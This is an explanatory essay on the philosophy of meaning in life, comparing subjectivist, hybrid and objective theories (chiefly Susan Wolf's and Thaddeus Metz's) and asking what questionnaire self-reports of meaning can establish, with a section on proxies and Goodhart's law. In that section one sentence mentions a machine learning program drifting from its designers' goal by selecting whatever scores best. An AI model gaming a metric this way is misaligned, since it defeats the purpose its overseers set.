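# Objective meaning in life and the limits of self-report

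## What "meaning in life" means and what a self-report can say about it

Meaning in life is a value that one person's life can have to a greater or lesser degree. Philosophers ask what gives a life this value. Psychologists mostly study an easier question, whether people feel that their own lives matter, make sense or have a purpose. That feeling is felt meaning, and the answer or score a person gives when a researcher asks about it is reported meaning. Meaning, felt meaning and reported meaning can differ, and how much they differ depends on what meaning in life is.

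Suppose two people fill in the same questionnaire. One has been nursing a sick parent for two years, and the other spends all day copying out *War and Peace* by hand, over and over. Both find their days absorbing, and both honestly circle 6 out of 7. The philosopher Susan Wolf (2010) invented the copyist in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* to test the idea that fulfillment is all that counts. She did not expect everyone to react to him alike, partly because people dislike judging a life negatively when the person living it would disagree. Still, the copying meets nobody's need, unlike the nursing, and their identical scores don't reflect this difference in objective worth, which is the value that an activity, person or cause has whether or not the individual cares about it.

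### A distinct kind of value

Questions about the meaning *of* life usually concern humanity or the universe as a whole, such as whether it has a purpose and whether God gave it one. Meaning *in* life concerns individual lives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, many people think a person's life can have meaning even if there is no cosmic meaning. Most analytic philosophers now work on meaning in life.

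Meaning is also distinct from happiness. Wolf observes that riding a roller coaster gives pleasure but little fulfillment, while caring for an ailing friend can be fulfilling but also stressful and painful. Few philosophers think a simulated life in Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine would be meaningful, however happy it was. Felt meaning is harder to separate from happiness. Antti Kauppinen's *Meaning and Happiness* (2014) argues that a sense of purpose is part of happiness, because happiness consists largely of positive emotions and moods, and a sense of purpose is made up of such states (pride, fulfillment, confident hope). If he is right, someone exhausted by caring for a friend is happier than she would be without her sense of purpose, but whether her life is meaningful is a separate question.

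Meaning also differs from moral rightness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last revised June 2026), making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning without making anyone morally better. These distinctions are conceptual, so it could still be true that an immoral or miserable life cannot be very meaningful. Having a less meaningful life also does not imply lower moral standing, since one can hold that some lives are less meaningful than others and that everyone's interests count equally.

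Most philosophers treat meaning as good for its own sake, rather than only as a means to health or contentment. Most also treat it as a matter of degree, so one decade of a life can have more meaning than another. Some think there is also negative meaning, or "anti-meaning". On their view, gratuitous cruelty subtracts from a life's meaning, whereas an idle afternoon adds none. A seven-point questionnaire about how meaningful life feels has no obvious way to record anti-meaning.

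### Three families of theory

Subjectivism is the view that a life's meaning depends on the person's own attitudes. Subjectivists differ over what matters most, with Harry Frankfurt choosing caring or loving, and others choosing fulfillment or reaching one's most important goals. Part of the view's appeal is that subjectivists do not have to explain where objective value comes from. The difficulty is that almost anything could make a life meaningful if the person had the right attitude toward it. One well-known counterexample is a person who succeeds in keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Some subjectivists accept that such a life could be meaningful. Others add conditions, for example that the person must judge that there is good reason to value the project for its own sake.

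Hybrid theories require both a suitable attitude and an object of objective worth. In Wolf's influential version, meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", and the person must also engage actively with the object, by creating, protecting or promoting it. A person therefore gets no meaning from devotion to something worthless, or from worthwhile work they don't care about.

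On a purely objective theory, a person's attitudes may help to bring about meaning in their life, but they are not part of what makes it meaningful. Someone who enjoys medical research will probably do more of it, but the enjoyment itself adds no meaning. Consequentialists, who judge a life by the good it produces, offer the clearest examples. Kauppinen also holds that whether people find their lives meaningful is irrelevant to whether they are. But he requires that a person aim at the valuable thing, so a benefit produced by accident does not count.

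Many objectivists find the purely objective theory too austere. Robert Audi and Thaddeus Metz take a position between it and the hybrid theory: a life can be meaningful without subjective attraction, but attraction can make it more so. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a stereotyped Mother Teresa who is bored by her charity work and alienated from it. On their view, her life has some meaning because the work is worth doing, and would have more if she took pride in it.

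### Four combinations of feeling and worth

A life can have felt meaning, objective worth, both, or neither. The nurse has both, the copyist has only felt meaning, and the bored charity worker has only objective worth. Kauppinen gives the example of timesheets that somebody shreds unread. If we add that the clerk who fills them in finds the job pointless, the clerk has neither.

| Life | Subjectivism | Hybrid theory | Objectivism with a helping role for feeling | Purely objective theory |
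|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: feeling and worth | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful, and more so for the feeling | Meaningful |
| Copyist: feeling, no worth | Meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Charity worker: worth, no feeling | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Somewhat meaningful | Meaningful |
| Clerk: neither | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

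The table simplifies subjectivism by using felt meaning to represent the attitude that makes a life meaningful. A subjectivist who bases meaning on achieving goals could count the charity worker's life as meaningful if relieving poverty was her highest aim and she achieved it, even if the work bored her.

Every theory gives the same answer for the nurse and the clerk, so the choice of theory matters only for the copyist and the charity worker. If all four people answer a questionnaire honestly, their scores depend only on how they feel. The scores therefore group the copyist with the nurse and the charity worker with the clerk, as the subjectivist column does. A researcher who treats the scores as a measure of meaning is assuming subjectivism, whether or not she intends to.

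### Three ways a report can fail

A self-report can misstate how meaningful a person's life feels. Schlegel and Hicks (2016), in *Reflections on the Scientific Study of Meaning in Life*, list the desire to present oneself well and memory biases among the influences on self-reports. The nurse might circle 6 because a 3 would sound as if she resented her parent. Schlegel and Hicks add that some people have never wondered whether their lives have meaning, and the usual scales give them no way to say so. They have to produce a number on the spot, and it probably doesn't mean the same as the number from someone who has thought about the question for years. This kind of error is a problem whichever theory of meaning in life is correct, including subjectivism.

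People can accurately report that their lives feel meaningful and still be wrong about whether they are. A clerk might love his timesheets and believe in them even though they will only be shredded. Kauppinen takes this case to show that people can be wrong about how meaningful their lives are. He also points out that people who want more meaningful lives want to do something different, and would not settle for a different attitude to what they already do. Psychologists' definitions often rule out this kind of mistake. Roy Baumeister and his co-authors, for instance, define meaning in life as a person's assessment of whether their life has purpose and value.

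Whether such mistakes are possible, and in which direction, depends on the theory. If meaning is felt fulfillment, the feeling cannot be wrong. If a hybrid theory is true, people can feel fulfilled and still lack meaning, but those who feel no fulfillment do lack it, because the theory requires fulfillment. Kauppinen counts this against Wolf, because it makes people infallible judges of meaninglessness. On a purely objective theory, people can be wrong in either direction, and the charity worker who thinks she has wasted her life is mistaken. An honest low score is therefore good evidence of a life without meaning on the first two theories, but weak evidence on the third.

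The self-report question may also not be about worth. Schlegel and Hicks give "Is your life meaningful?" as a typical item, which respondents rate from 1 to 7. The item doesn't specify whether they should consider how their life feels or what it is good for. Wolf thinks people tend to mean different things depending on whose life they are judging. When they complain that their own lives lack meaning, they are usually missing something in the quality of their experience, but when they name other people's meaningful lives, they think of Gandhi or Einstein and what those people did. If she is right, the copyist who circles 6 has given a true answer to a question about fulfillment. Kauppinen disagrees, arguing that people in a crisis of meaning worry that their lives *are* empty, not merely that they feel empty. On that reading, the same 6 expresses a false view about the worth of copying.

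These failures need different remedies. Anonymity may reduce the pressure to look good, but it will not correct a respondent's misplaced devotion or add a question about worth. Schlegel and Hicks concede that self-reports alone are incomplete and recommend three other kinds of evidence: ratings by people who know the respondent, observations of behavior, and facts about how the person's life has gone. For example, they suggest that being a social worker might be a sign of a meaningful life. This is reasonable, but it relies on the researcher's prior judgment that social work is worth doing. Ratings by acquaintances have a related weakness, since a roommate may be judging the respondent's mood. Schlegel and Hicks also defend the existing scales, citing a study in which self-reported purpose predicted mortality ten years later. The scores evidently track something important, but a link with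 survival does not distinguish the nurse from the copyist, since both may live equally long.

### Proxies and targets

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of the thing they care about. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. Reported meaning is starting to take on a similar official role. In its updated guidelines on measuring subjective well-being, the OECD (2025) recommends that official surveys cover people's evaluations of their lives, their day-to-day emotions, and eudaimonia, which includes a sense of meaning and purpose.

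A proxy can be quite accurate until people start acting on it. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give the example of Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid residents one cent for every rat's tail. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged. A tail had been decent evidence of a dead rat before the bounty, but the payment gave people a reason to supply tails without killing rats.

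Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control, and distinguishes several ways in which this happens. John and colleagues point out that it can happen without any intent to deceive, as when a machine learning program that merely selects whatever scores best drifts away from its designers' goal. They also stress that the failure is often only partial.

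In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth examines a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose the value of a situation depends on *n* features, but the proxy measures only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses some of them. Fully optimizing the proxy then reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, one can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a measured feature, which raises the score.

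Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, with total value *x* + *y* and a resource limit of 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. The best point is about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64. Someone who starts from (3, 3), worth 6, and maximizes happiness alone ends near (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), worth 4, the same policy brings a small improvement. The harm therefore depends on how much of the omitted good there was to lose. Neth's general condition for harm is that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that any situation with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. His results concern the long run, so a proxy may be a good guide at first and fail later.

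How this applies to reported meaning again depends on the theory. If meaning is felt fulfillment, as some subjectivists hold, the score measures the right thing but may come to measure it inaccurately. On a hybrid theory, the score measures one necessary ingredient and omits the other, which is close to the case Neth models. On a purely objective theory, feeling is not part of meaning, and the score is useful only to the extent that people tend to feel their lives are meaningful when they are. The model also assumes that the features compete for resources. Felt meaning and worth at least sometimes do, since an hour spent copying *War and Peace* is an hour not spent at a parent's bedside, but they can also rise together, as they do for the nurse.

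## Wolf's theory: fulfillment from things worth caring about

Wolf calls her hybrid theory the Fitting Fulfillment View. It connects feeling and worth more closely than a theory that simply requires both. On her account, finding something fulfilling involves judging that it is worth doing, and that judgment can be wrong.

Wolf begins by arguing that people sometimes act out of love, not just for their own good or out of duty, as philosophers often assume. She gives the example of staying up all night to get the wings right on her daughter's butterfly costume. She would be better off asleep and has no duty to sew good wings, but she does it for her daughter's sake, much as a cellist practices for the sake of the music. She calls such motives "reasons of love" and thinks that responding to them is at the core of living a meaningful life. They can also lead people astray. People overwater the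 plants they love, or devote themselves to something that does not merit it, like a woman who gives up her career, home and friends for a man who doesn't deserve her. The theory therefore covers only love for things worthy of it.

### Two pieces of popular advice

Wolf supports her view with a method she takes from Aristotle. She starts from what most people, or wise people, already believe, and prefers a theory that explains and reconciles those beliefs. She picks two beliefs that are often given as advice on how to live. One is that you should find your passion, because it doesn't matter what you do as long as you love it. The other is that you should become part of something larger than yourself.

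The advice to find your passion is partly right, because fulfillment is a distinctive good. People accept a great deal of stress and disappointment to train for a triathlon or campaign for a candidate, and someone with a good job, a loving family and a healthy body can still feel that something is missing. But if fulfillment were all that mattered, a life spent smoking pot or solving Sudoku puzzles all day would be as good as any other that felt equally fulfilling. Since readers may be reluctant to judge even imaginary people, Wolf tests the idea on a figure from myth.

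### Sisyphus and the drug

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. His task is boring, difficult and futile, and philosophers have long used him as the model of a meaningless existence. In *Good and Evil* (1970), Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought this would turn a dreadful existence into a very good one.

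Wolf points out that the drug ends the boredom but leaves the work as futile as before. Many people will feel that something desirable is still missing from Sisyphus's life. In the example, his life already feels as good as it can, so what is missing must be something about what he is doing. Someone who agrees with Taylor that nothing is missing has no reason to draw this conclusion, and Wolf does not claim that everyone will agree with her.

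She can then think of only two explanations for why a man would find stone-rolling fulfilling. The drug may have deluded him, so that he sees something in stone-rolling that isn't there. Or it may have lowered his intelligence and imagination, so that he no longer notices how dull and futile the work is, or compares it with better things he might have been doing. Either way, he is worse off in at least one respect than when he was miserable. Wolf leaves open whether he is worse off overall. People who agree with John Stuart Mill that a dissatisfied human is better off than a satisfied pig may think he is. Others will say that if he has to roll stones anyway, he might as well enjoy it.

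Wolf finds delusion the more plausible explanation because she thinks fulfillment has a cognitive component. Eating a perfectly ripe peach can be an intense pleasure, but people would not naturally call it fulfilling. She says that finding something fulfilling means seeing it as good or worthwhile in some way that doesn't depend on oneself. If she is right, the drugged Sisyphus has a false belief as well as an unusual taste, and that belief makes his fulfillment defective, much as pride in a medal is defective if somebody else won the race.

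A third possibility seems to be that Sisyphus knows stone-rolling is pointless, sees the alternatives clearly, and simply likes it. Wolf could answer that he then enjoys his work without finding it fulfilling. This answer is consistent, but it relies on a fairly strict sense of "fulfilling", and people who fill in questionnaires may use the word more loosely. *Fulfillment and Fitting Fulfillment* (2016), a reply to Wolf, accepts that meaning requires an objective standard but doubts that purely subjective fulfillment is possible. If such fulfillment is impossible, no drug could produce the Sisyphus Taylor describes.

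### Why the two conditions must connect

Sisyphus might seem to lack involvement in something larger than himself. Wolf takes the advice to be part of something larger than oneself to mean that people should involve themselves with something whose value has its source outside them, such as a sick parent, philosophy or basketball. "Larger" can't refer to size, since Sisyphus's stone may be enormous. It also can't mean "more important", because then nobody could find meaning in caring for one disabled partner or one frail parent, whose life is presumably worth the same as the carer's.

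Wolf rejects what she calls the Bipartite View, that a life is meaningful if it meets two requirements: the person finds it fulfilling, and it contributes to something of independent value. She argues that if meaning is a single kind of value, it would be puzzling for it to depend on two unrelated conditions. She also gives two examples in which adding independent value to a fulfilled life seems to achieve nothing.

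Suppose that, without Sisyphus knowing it, his stone-rolling scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community and spread terror and disease. Or suppose that smoke from the contented pot-smoker drifts next door and eases the pain of a neighbor with AIDS. Both people are fulfilled and both do some good, so the Bipartite View counts their lives as meaningful. But if they do not care about these benefits, Wolf sees no more reason to call their lives meaningful than if the benefits did not exist, because the good they do is unrelated to what fulfills them.

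The person must therefore be responding partly to the activity's worth. Hiekel (2018), in *Fitting Fulfilment*, finds four requirements on worth in Wolf's writings. It must be independent of the individual, it must be the ground of the individual's fulfillment, and the individual must be able both to recognize it and to be mistaken about it. The vulture-scaring Sisyphus fails the second requirement. His work has worth, but he would be just as fulfilled if it had none.

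This example suggests only that accidental benefits don't count, and Kauppinen, who does not require fulfillment, agrees. To show that a person must also *feel* something, Wolf needs people who know their work is valuable but are unmoved by it. Her cases are the alienated housewife, the conscripted soldier and the assembly line worker. They may recognize the value of what they do but reasonably feel that their lives lack something, which she thinks they might call meaning.

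These cases are less decisive than the vultures. Wolf herself writes that it would be going too far to call such lives utterly meaningless, and that what this valuable work adds to the quality of the workers' own lives is "limited at best". She firmly claims that something important is missing, but philosophers can agree with that and disagree about what it is. In *Affinity, Worth, and Fecundity*, Partridge (2020) argues that the housewife lacks happiness, in a rich sense that includes emotional engagement with one's life, and that her life may have plenty of meaning. If Wolf is right, the housewife's low score on a questionnaire would show a shortage of meaning, but if Partridge is right, it may show only that she is unhappy.

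### Active engagement and failed projects

The theory also requires active engagement, a condition that Partridge traces through Wolf's earlier papers. In those papers, a character called the Blob spends every day and night watching sitcoms and drinking beer, a life that is pleasant enough but accomplishes nothing. Activity alone isn't enough, since another of Wolf's characters, an executive, works seven days a week under great stress merely to accumulate personal wealth. Partridge concludes that "active engagement" is a demanding notion that requires projects people identify with and can be proud of.

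Some of those earlier characters do care about the right kind of thing but fail. A manufacturer builds a company to leave to his children, and the product becomes obsolete just as he retires. A scientist is about to make an important discovery when somebody else publishes it. The poet and philosopher John Koethe, one of four commentators in Wolf's book, observes that a "project of objective value" could mean either a valuable kind of project or a project that actually succeeds. Writing poetry is a valuable kind of activity, for example, but a particular poet may write only drivel.

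Wolf replies that success matters as well. People want meaning partly so that they can look at their lives from a detached point of view and take pride in them, and results count from that point of view. Parents may have the best intentions and still bring up their children in an atmosphere of insecurity and distrust. But she thinks failure seldom makes the whole effort worthless. The scientist who failed to find a certain protein was also doing scientific research, as she would agree, and science advances through the work of a whole community. She may also have intentionally taught and encouraged students. Her patience and integrity arguably have value in themselves, and the failure may guide later work. How much meaning remains depends on the details of the case.

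Robert Adams, another commentator, gives a more dramatic example of failure. Claus von Stauffenberg tried to kill Hitler and overthrow the Nazi regime on July 20, 1944. The plot failed, and hundreds of people died as a result, including him. Adams believes Stauffenberg's life was nevertheless extremely meaningful, and Wolf agrees. One of Stauffenberg's aims was to show the world that some Germans had resisted Hitler, and he achieved it. She adds that even if the regime had kept the plot secret, his courage and integrity would have entitled him to more pride than most people can take in projects that succeed.

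Artists can be in a harder position than Stauffenberg, because they may be unable to tell whether they have failed. Koethe's examples include the French writer Raymond Roussel, who thought himself the equal of Dante and Shakespeare and closed his curtains when he wrote, for fear that the light from his pen would endanger the world outside. Roussel has had distinguished admirers, but he is not generally ranked with Dante and Shakespeare. Koethe argues that ambitious art has no clear criteria of success, and that the artist's passion feels the same whether or not the work is any good. Praise isn't conclusive either, since the public may accept a work too readily. Wolf concedes that such artists may have meaningful lives without being able to know it, and thinks they have to live with the uncertainty. If asked whether their lives are meaningful, they could answer sincerely but still be guessing.

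### Whether fulfillment is the right word

Adams doubts that meaning requires any feeling of fulfillment. Late on the day of the failed coup, someone who spoke to Stauffenberg thought he looked "indescribably sad". Adams thinks that even if Stauffenberg had judged his life meaningless in his despair, it would be very implausible to conclude that it was. He suggests that, on the subjective side, it may be enough to love something and act coherently out of that love. Moods that are not about anything, such as feeling vaguely up or down, probably have no bearing on meaning.

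Wolf accepts much of this. She admits that "fulfillment" wrongly suggests both success and pleasure, and that no single feeling runs through every meaningful life. Writing a book involves proofreading it, and raising a child may involve sitting in rush hour traffic after music lessons. A person in a slump may feel alienated from all her projects and later recover her sense of their meaning without changing any of them.

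But Wolf doesn't think love alone is enough either. The housewife may love her family and the soldier his country, yet both may feel trapped in a role that leaves no room for their own passions and abilities. They lack something closer to fulfillment than to love. Wolf eventually gives up looking for one word and settles for a range of positive attitudes, including love and fulfillment, that are directed at some object or activity and lie at the opposite end of the spectrum from boredom, emptiness and alienation.

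This is sensible, but it makes the subjective condition harder to measure. Asking the soldier how fulfilling the work feels and how much he or she loves it could give opposite results, and the theory has no exact rule for combining them. People may also find a project absorbing for years and later dismiss it, or regard a task as drudgery and later be proud of it. Wolf thinks the meaning people find while living is probably the most desirable kind, but she gives some credit to hindsight and admits she doesn't know how to weigh the two. Someone who fills in a questionnaire once supplies only one of these perspectives.

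### What counts as worth

The housewife complains about how her life feels, but the drugged Sisyphus has no complaint, so Wolf needs to explain why worth should matter to people who already feel fulfilled. She appeals to a common wish to see one's life as valuable from a point of view other than one's own. This wish has social roots, since people who do something of independent value can share that value with others who appreciate it. A scorned artist may keep going because she thinks her work is good and someone may eventually recognize that. Merely believing that one's life has such value does not satisfy the wish, just as believing one has company does not satisfy the wish not to be alone.

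Wolf's idea of independent value has two requirements. First, an activity's value must not be only for the person doing it. Eating fine chocolates fails this requirement because it benefits only the eater and produces nothing else of value. Second, the standard of value must be independent of the person, so that her judgment could be mistaken. People can overvalue an activity, as when someone on drugs finds it fascinating to count bathroom tiles, or undervalue one, as Tolstoy did when for a time he could see no value in his own novels.

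The things a person cares about must also be worth the amount of devotion they get. A goldfish's comfort or one more copy of *War and Peace* may have some worth, but not enough to justify building a life around it when there is so much else to do. Wolf gives no formula for weighing worth against devotion, and no theory of value. She calls the objectivity of value an unsolved problem in philosophy.

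Wolf also allows that value can develop around something that had little at first. Running around trying to throw a ball through a hoop isn't especially valuable, but basketball has given players and fans a chance to develop skills, make friends and share an enthusiasm. She makes this point in reply to the other two commentators, Nomy Arpaly and Jonathan Haidt, who doubt that meaning requires objective worth. Serio (2020), in *If Goldfish Give Us Meaning in Life, What's Next?*, considers it a change of theory, because people would no longer have to love something valuable as long as enough valuable things surrounded what they loved. Nazis who held a bake sale to pay for a night of vandalism could then gain meaning from the friendships they made there.

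Wolf can answer the extreme case, since she holds that nobody can get meaning from a project of wholly negative value. Serio acknowledges that one could also say friendship in the service of an evil cause makes matters worse. Neither answer settles how to judge a project that does moderate harm but also brings people together.

If worth can grow in this way, knowing what an activity is tells us little about its value in a particular life. Wolf mentions crossword puzzles, which are a harmless daily ritual for many people. Will Shortz, the crossword editor of the *New York Times*, built a college degree and a career around them. To check people's reports against the facts of their lives, as Schlegel and Hicks recommend, a researcher would need to know what role an activity plays as well as what it is.

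### A theory that does not rank lives

Wolf warns twice against using her theory to compare people. The purpose of thinking about meaning, she writes, is "not to produce a meaningfulness scale for ranking lives". She is partly concerned about elitism, because people who judge the value of others' activities, including her, are liable to be narrow-minded or biased. She also asks how the life of a housecleaner or a truck driver compares with that of a Supreme Court justice, and says that some questions of this kind may have no answer, and may not be worth pursuing even if they do.

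Numerical scores place all lives on one scale. If the housecleaner scores 5.8 and the justice 5.6, the housecleaner ranks higher. This is harmless if the numbers describe only how the two feel, because feelings may well be comparable even where the lives are not. On Wolf's theory, it would be a mistake to conclude that the housecleaner's life has slightly more meaning. Group averages have the same weakness, since comparing two towns that differ by 0.2 requires all their inhabitants to fit on one scale.

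The warning still allows some comparisons. Wolf distinguishes barely meaningful lives from robustly meaningful ones, and she clearly thinks the Tolstoy-copier's life falls short. Her theory seems compatible with a few broad categories, but not with precise scores. It also gives little support to maximizing a score. She thinks it is a great good for a life to be robustly meaningful, but says it may not be reasonable, or even intelligible, to want one's life to be as meaningful as possible. In social policy, she favors giving people opportunities such as music lessons, arts programs in schools, and national parks.

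Scores may also mislead because a questionnaire makes everyone consider whether their life is meaningful, including people who have lived well without asking. According to Wolf, people whose lives are meaningful may never need to think about whether they are, because their attention is on their children or their research. She adds that people who try too hard to live meaningfully are likely to defeat their own purpose, since meaning requires an interest in things other than oneself.

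### What an honest answer can establish

Suppose the drugged Sisyphus fills in a questionnaire and honestly circles 7 out of 7. If he means that he finds his life fulfilling, then on Wolf's theory he is strongly attracted to rolling stones and believes that doing so is worthwhile. His answer does not establish that it *is* worthwhile.

The Sisyphus who scares off vultures without knowing it would also circle 7, and so would a Sisyphus who knew about the vultures, cared about the villagers, and found it fulfilling to protect them. Only this last man's life is meaningful on Wolf's theory. To identify him, an interviewer would have to ask what he thinks he is achieving and then check whether he is achieving it. As Wolf notes, most people have families, friends, jobs and hobbies, so an interviewer can't tell from a single score for a whole life which of these the person has in mind, let alone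 which of them have worth.

Honest low scores are more informative, because Wolf's theory requires some positive attachment. But they can also be wrong. On Wolf's account, Tolstoy had done much to make his life meaningful but couldn't see it, so Kauppinen's complaint that Wolf makes people infallible judges of meaninglessness needs qualifying. A low score is strong evidence against meaning if the person has felt bored and alienated throughout, but much weaker evidence if she was absorbed in valuable work for years and now despairs about it.

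Reports from many people may also be indirect evidence of worth. Wolf expects that almost anything a significant number of people have valued over a long time is valuable, because something about it usually holds their interest. If thousands of people have found nursing fulfilling for generations, that is some evidence that nursing is worth doing, whereas one man's enthusiasm for copying out a novel is hardly any evidence that copying it is worthwhile. She doesn't regard such evidence as conclusive. Large numbers of people also compete at speed-eating, and she thinks whole societies have been wrong about art and morals.

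## Metz's theory: reason directed at the basic conditions of human life

Wolf does not explain what makes some things worth caring about. Thaddeus Metz tries to do so with his fundamentality theory. *A Critical Study of Subjective and Objective Components of Thaddeus Metz's Theory* (2022) gives its simplest form: a person's life is more meaningful the more she uses her reason in ways that "positively orient rationality towards fundamental conditions of human existence". In other words, people gain meaning by using their minds to support, understand or portray the things that shape much else in human life, even if they don't enjoy it.

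### From the good, the true and the beautiful

Metz (2011), in *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, starts from people whose lives seem to have had great meaning: Mother Teresa and Nelson Mandela for what they did for others, Einstein and Darwin for what they discovered, and Dostoyevsky and Picasso for their art. He looks for one property that explains why all three kinds of achievement add so much meaning. To find it, he examines what is wrong with each of seven earlier proposals.

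Metz rejects several accounts of what makes lives like Mother Teresa's and Mandela's meaningful. Absorption in something outside oneself isn't enough, because people also get absorbed in soap operas and video games. Close attention to real things isn't enough either, because the thing could be a stranger's navel. Richard Taylor, who had once thought that a drug could give Sisyphus a good life, later decided that meaning comes from creativity, but Mother Teresa changed bedpans and comforted lepers, which takes little originality. Serving interests all humans share also falls short as an explanation, because everyone has an interest in trimmed toenails, and a career of trimming them would be far less meaningful than Mandela's. Metz also rejects the answer that these people all pursued highly valuable goals, because he wants to know what makes the goals valuable.

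Metz himself answers that toenails make little difference to the rest of a person's life. A fundamental condition causes or explains many other things, whether in a typical human life, in the history of the species or in the environment people live in. A condition can be necessary without being fundamental. Metz (2014), in *Fundamental conditions of human existence as the ground of life's meaning*, compares a company's chief executive with its janitor. The company needs both, but the chief executive's decisions explain much more of what happens there, including what the janitor does. Similarly, people are alive today only because no asteroid has wiped them out, but that fact explains hardly anything about how they live.

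Metz gives an example for each kind of achievement. Mandela struggled for more than 30 years to end apartheid, which severely restricted the choices of black South Africans, and people's choices account for much of the course of their lives. Einstein discovered how space and time work, and they account for much about the physical world. Counting the redheads in Beiseker, Alberta, would have taught him something that explains almost nothing else. Picasso's *Guernica* is about war, which explains a great deal of human history, unlike the number of toes people have.

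A fundamental condition of human life need not be good for reason directed at it to add meaning. In *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism*, a reply to critics, Metz (2015) points out that scientists and novelists gain meaning by revealing truths about gravity, which is neutral, and about war and xenophobia, which are bad. Starting a war presumably adds no meaning, because war threatens people's ability to direct their own lives.

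### The full version

Metz's 2013 book, *Meaning in Life*, adds several clauses, which Goetz (2014) quotes in full in a review. A person's life is more meaningful the more she uses reason to engage positively with fundamental conditions, or to oppose what threatens them, without violating certain moral constraints. Her life also gains meaning if its worse parts help bring about better parts toward the end, in a way that makes a compelling and ideally original story. It loses meaning the more she directs reason against fundamental conditions, or the more defects her life story has.

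The moral constraint rules out "degrading sacrifice". In Metz's view, if a doctor kills a patient who has a cold and uses the organs to save five people, the doctor gains little or no meaning from saving them. Meseroll (2016), in another review of *Meaning in Life*, sees a tension here, because Metz also holds that meaning is distinct from morality. But a theory can connect the two without treating them as the same. It can hold that immoral means reduce or remove the meaning of an achievement, and also that acting morally isn't enough to make a life meaningful.

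Metz illustrates the life-story clause with a young woman who engages in prostitution to pay for drugs and later becomes a counselor who helps others avoid that life. He thinks the pattern has meaning beyond what each period has on its own. Metz softened this part of the theory in 2015, after the philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein objected that the pattern connects two episodes and not a whole life. Metz still believes whole lives can have this kind of meaning, but he now says his main point would hold even if only long stretches of a life could. He also concedes that variety probably doesn't add meaning in itself, and suggests that development does.

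The subtraction clause covers anti-meaning, which is whatever reduces the meaning in a life. Metz's examples include blowing up the Sphinx, torturing people for fun, spreading nuclear waste and holding racist beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two papers from 2015 that also propose the idea, although *Review of Thaddeus Metz's Meaning in Life* (Kukita, 2015) suggests that Metz may be the only philosopher who holds it.

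### Metz's objections to Wolf

Meseroll lists three objections that Metz makes to Wolf's theory. One is that people can gain meaning from negative attitudes, such as hatred of injustice, sickness or poverty, whereas Wolf writes about attraction. Wolf might answer that someone who hates injustice loves justice. That is true of many campaigners, but perhaps not of someone whose only motive is anger at a particular cruelty.

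Metz also denies that meaning requires attraction. His example is a bored and alienated Mother Teresa who knowingly relieves the suffering of a great many people through sustained effort. Metz stresses the strength of will it takes to keep helping the sick amid boredom, stench, screaming and death. This example challenges Wolf's view more than her own examples of the conscripted soldier and the assembly line worker do, because Mother Teresa chose her work and achieved so much. But Wolf allows that such work may add a little meaning, so she and Metz disagree partly about how much it adds.

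Attraction can still add meaning on Metz's view, because he counts desires and emotions as part of a person's "rational nature" if they respond to her judgments. If she takes pride in relieving poverty because she judges the work important, her pride also directs reason toward a fundamental condition, and it adds meaning for the same reason the work does. But feelings can't replace the work, because wishing that the sick would get help, and being pleased when they do, doesn't help them.

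Meseroll doubts that enjoyment would have added any meaning to Mother Teresa's life, and suggests that it would only have made her life more meaningful *to her*. Metz can explain why enjoyment might add some meaning. But he also counts effort as a source of meaning, and Mother Teresa would need more willpower to do the same work if she were bored than if she were happy. Her boredom could therefore add some meaning to her life as well as take some away, and Metz has no exact rule for comparing the two amounts.

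Metz's remaining objection is that Wolf's notion of "objective attractiveness" is vague. Wolf would probably agree that her account is incomplete here. But Metz's critics make a similar complaint about his notion of "fundamental conditions".

### Is fundamentality the right notion?

Landau (2013), in *Conceptualizing great meaning in life*, calls Metz's theory probably the best of its kind, but argues that it wrongly counts some lives as highly meaningful and wrongly excludes others. For example, students who struggle to understand relativity are using reason to engage with space and time, sometimes with more effort than Einstein needed. Their studies may add some meaning to their lives, but not the great meaning that Einstein's discoveries added to his.

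Metz's solution is to require an advance on what came before. Landau objects that someone who diverts an asteroid or stops an epidemic only prevents things from getting worse. Metz replies that an advance can mean making things much better than they would otherwise have been. This amendment is reasonable and matches the credit people usually give to rescuers.

Necessary conditions are a bigger problem for the theory. Mother Teresa kept people alive, and they had to be alive to do anything else, but this doesn't explain why one of them fell in love and another took up a trade. Landau argues that if supporting a merely necessary condition can't bring great meaning, the theory wrongly excludes her. If it can, the theory has to include the Calcutta police chief who maintained order and the electricity workers who powered physicists' experiments.

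Metz had already argued that hunger, illness and pain stunt people's ability to choose, so relieving them supports something fundamental. Landau answers that the ability to choose is also just a necessary condition, because it doesn't explain why people choose one thing over another. The 2013 clause about opposing threats is a better defense. Someone who diverts an asteroid opposes a threat to every fundamental condition of human life, even though the absence of asteroids explains little. But the police chief also opposes threats, so Metz would have to say that the chief's work is less demanding than Mother Teresa's, or does less good.

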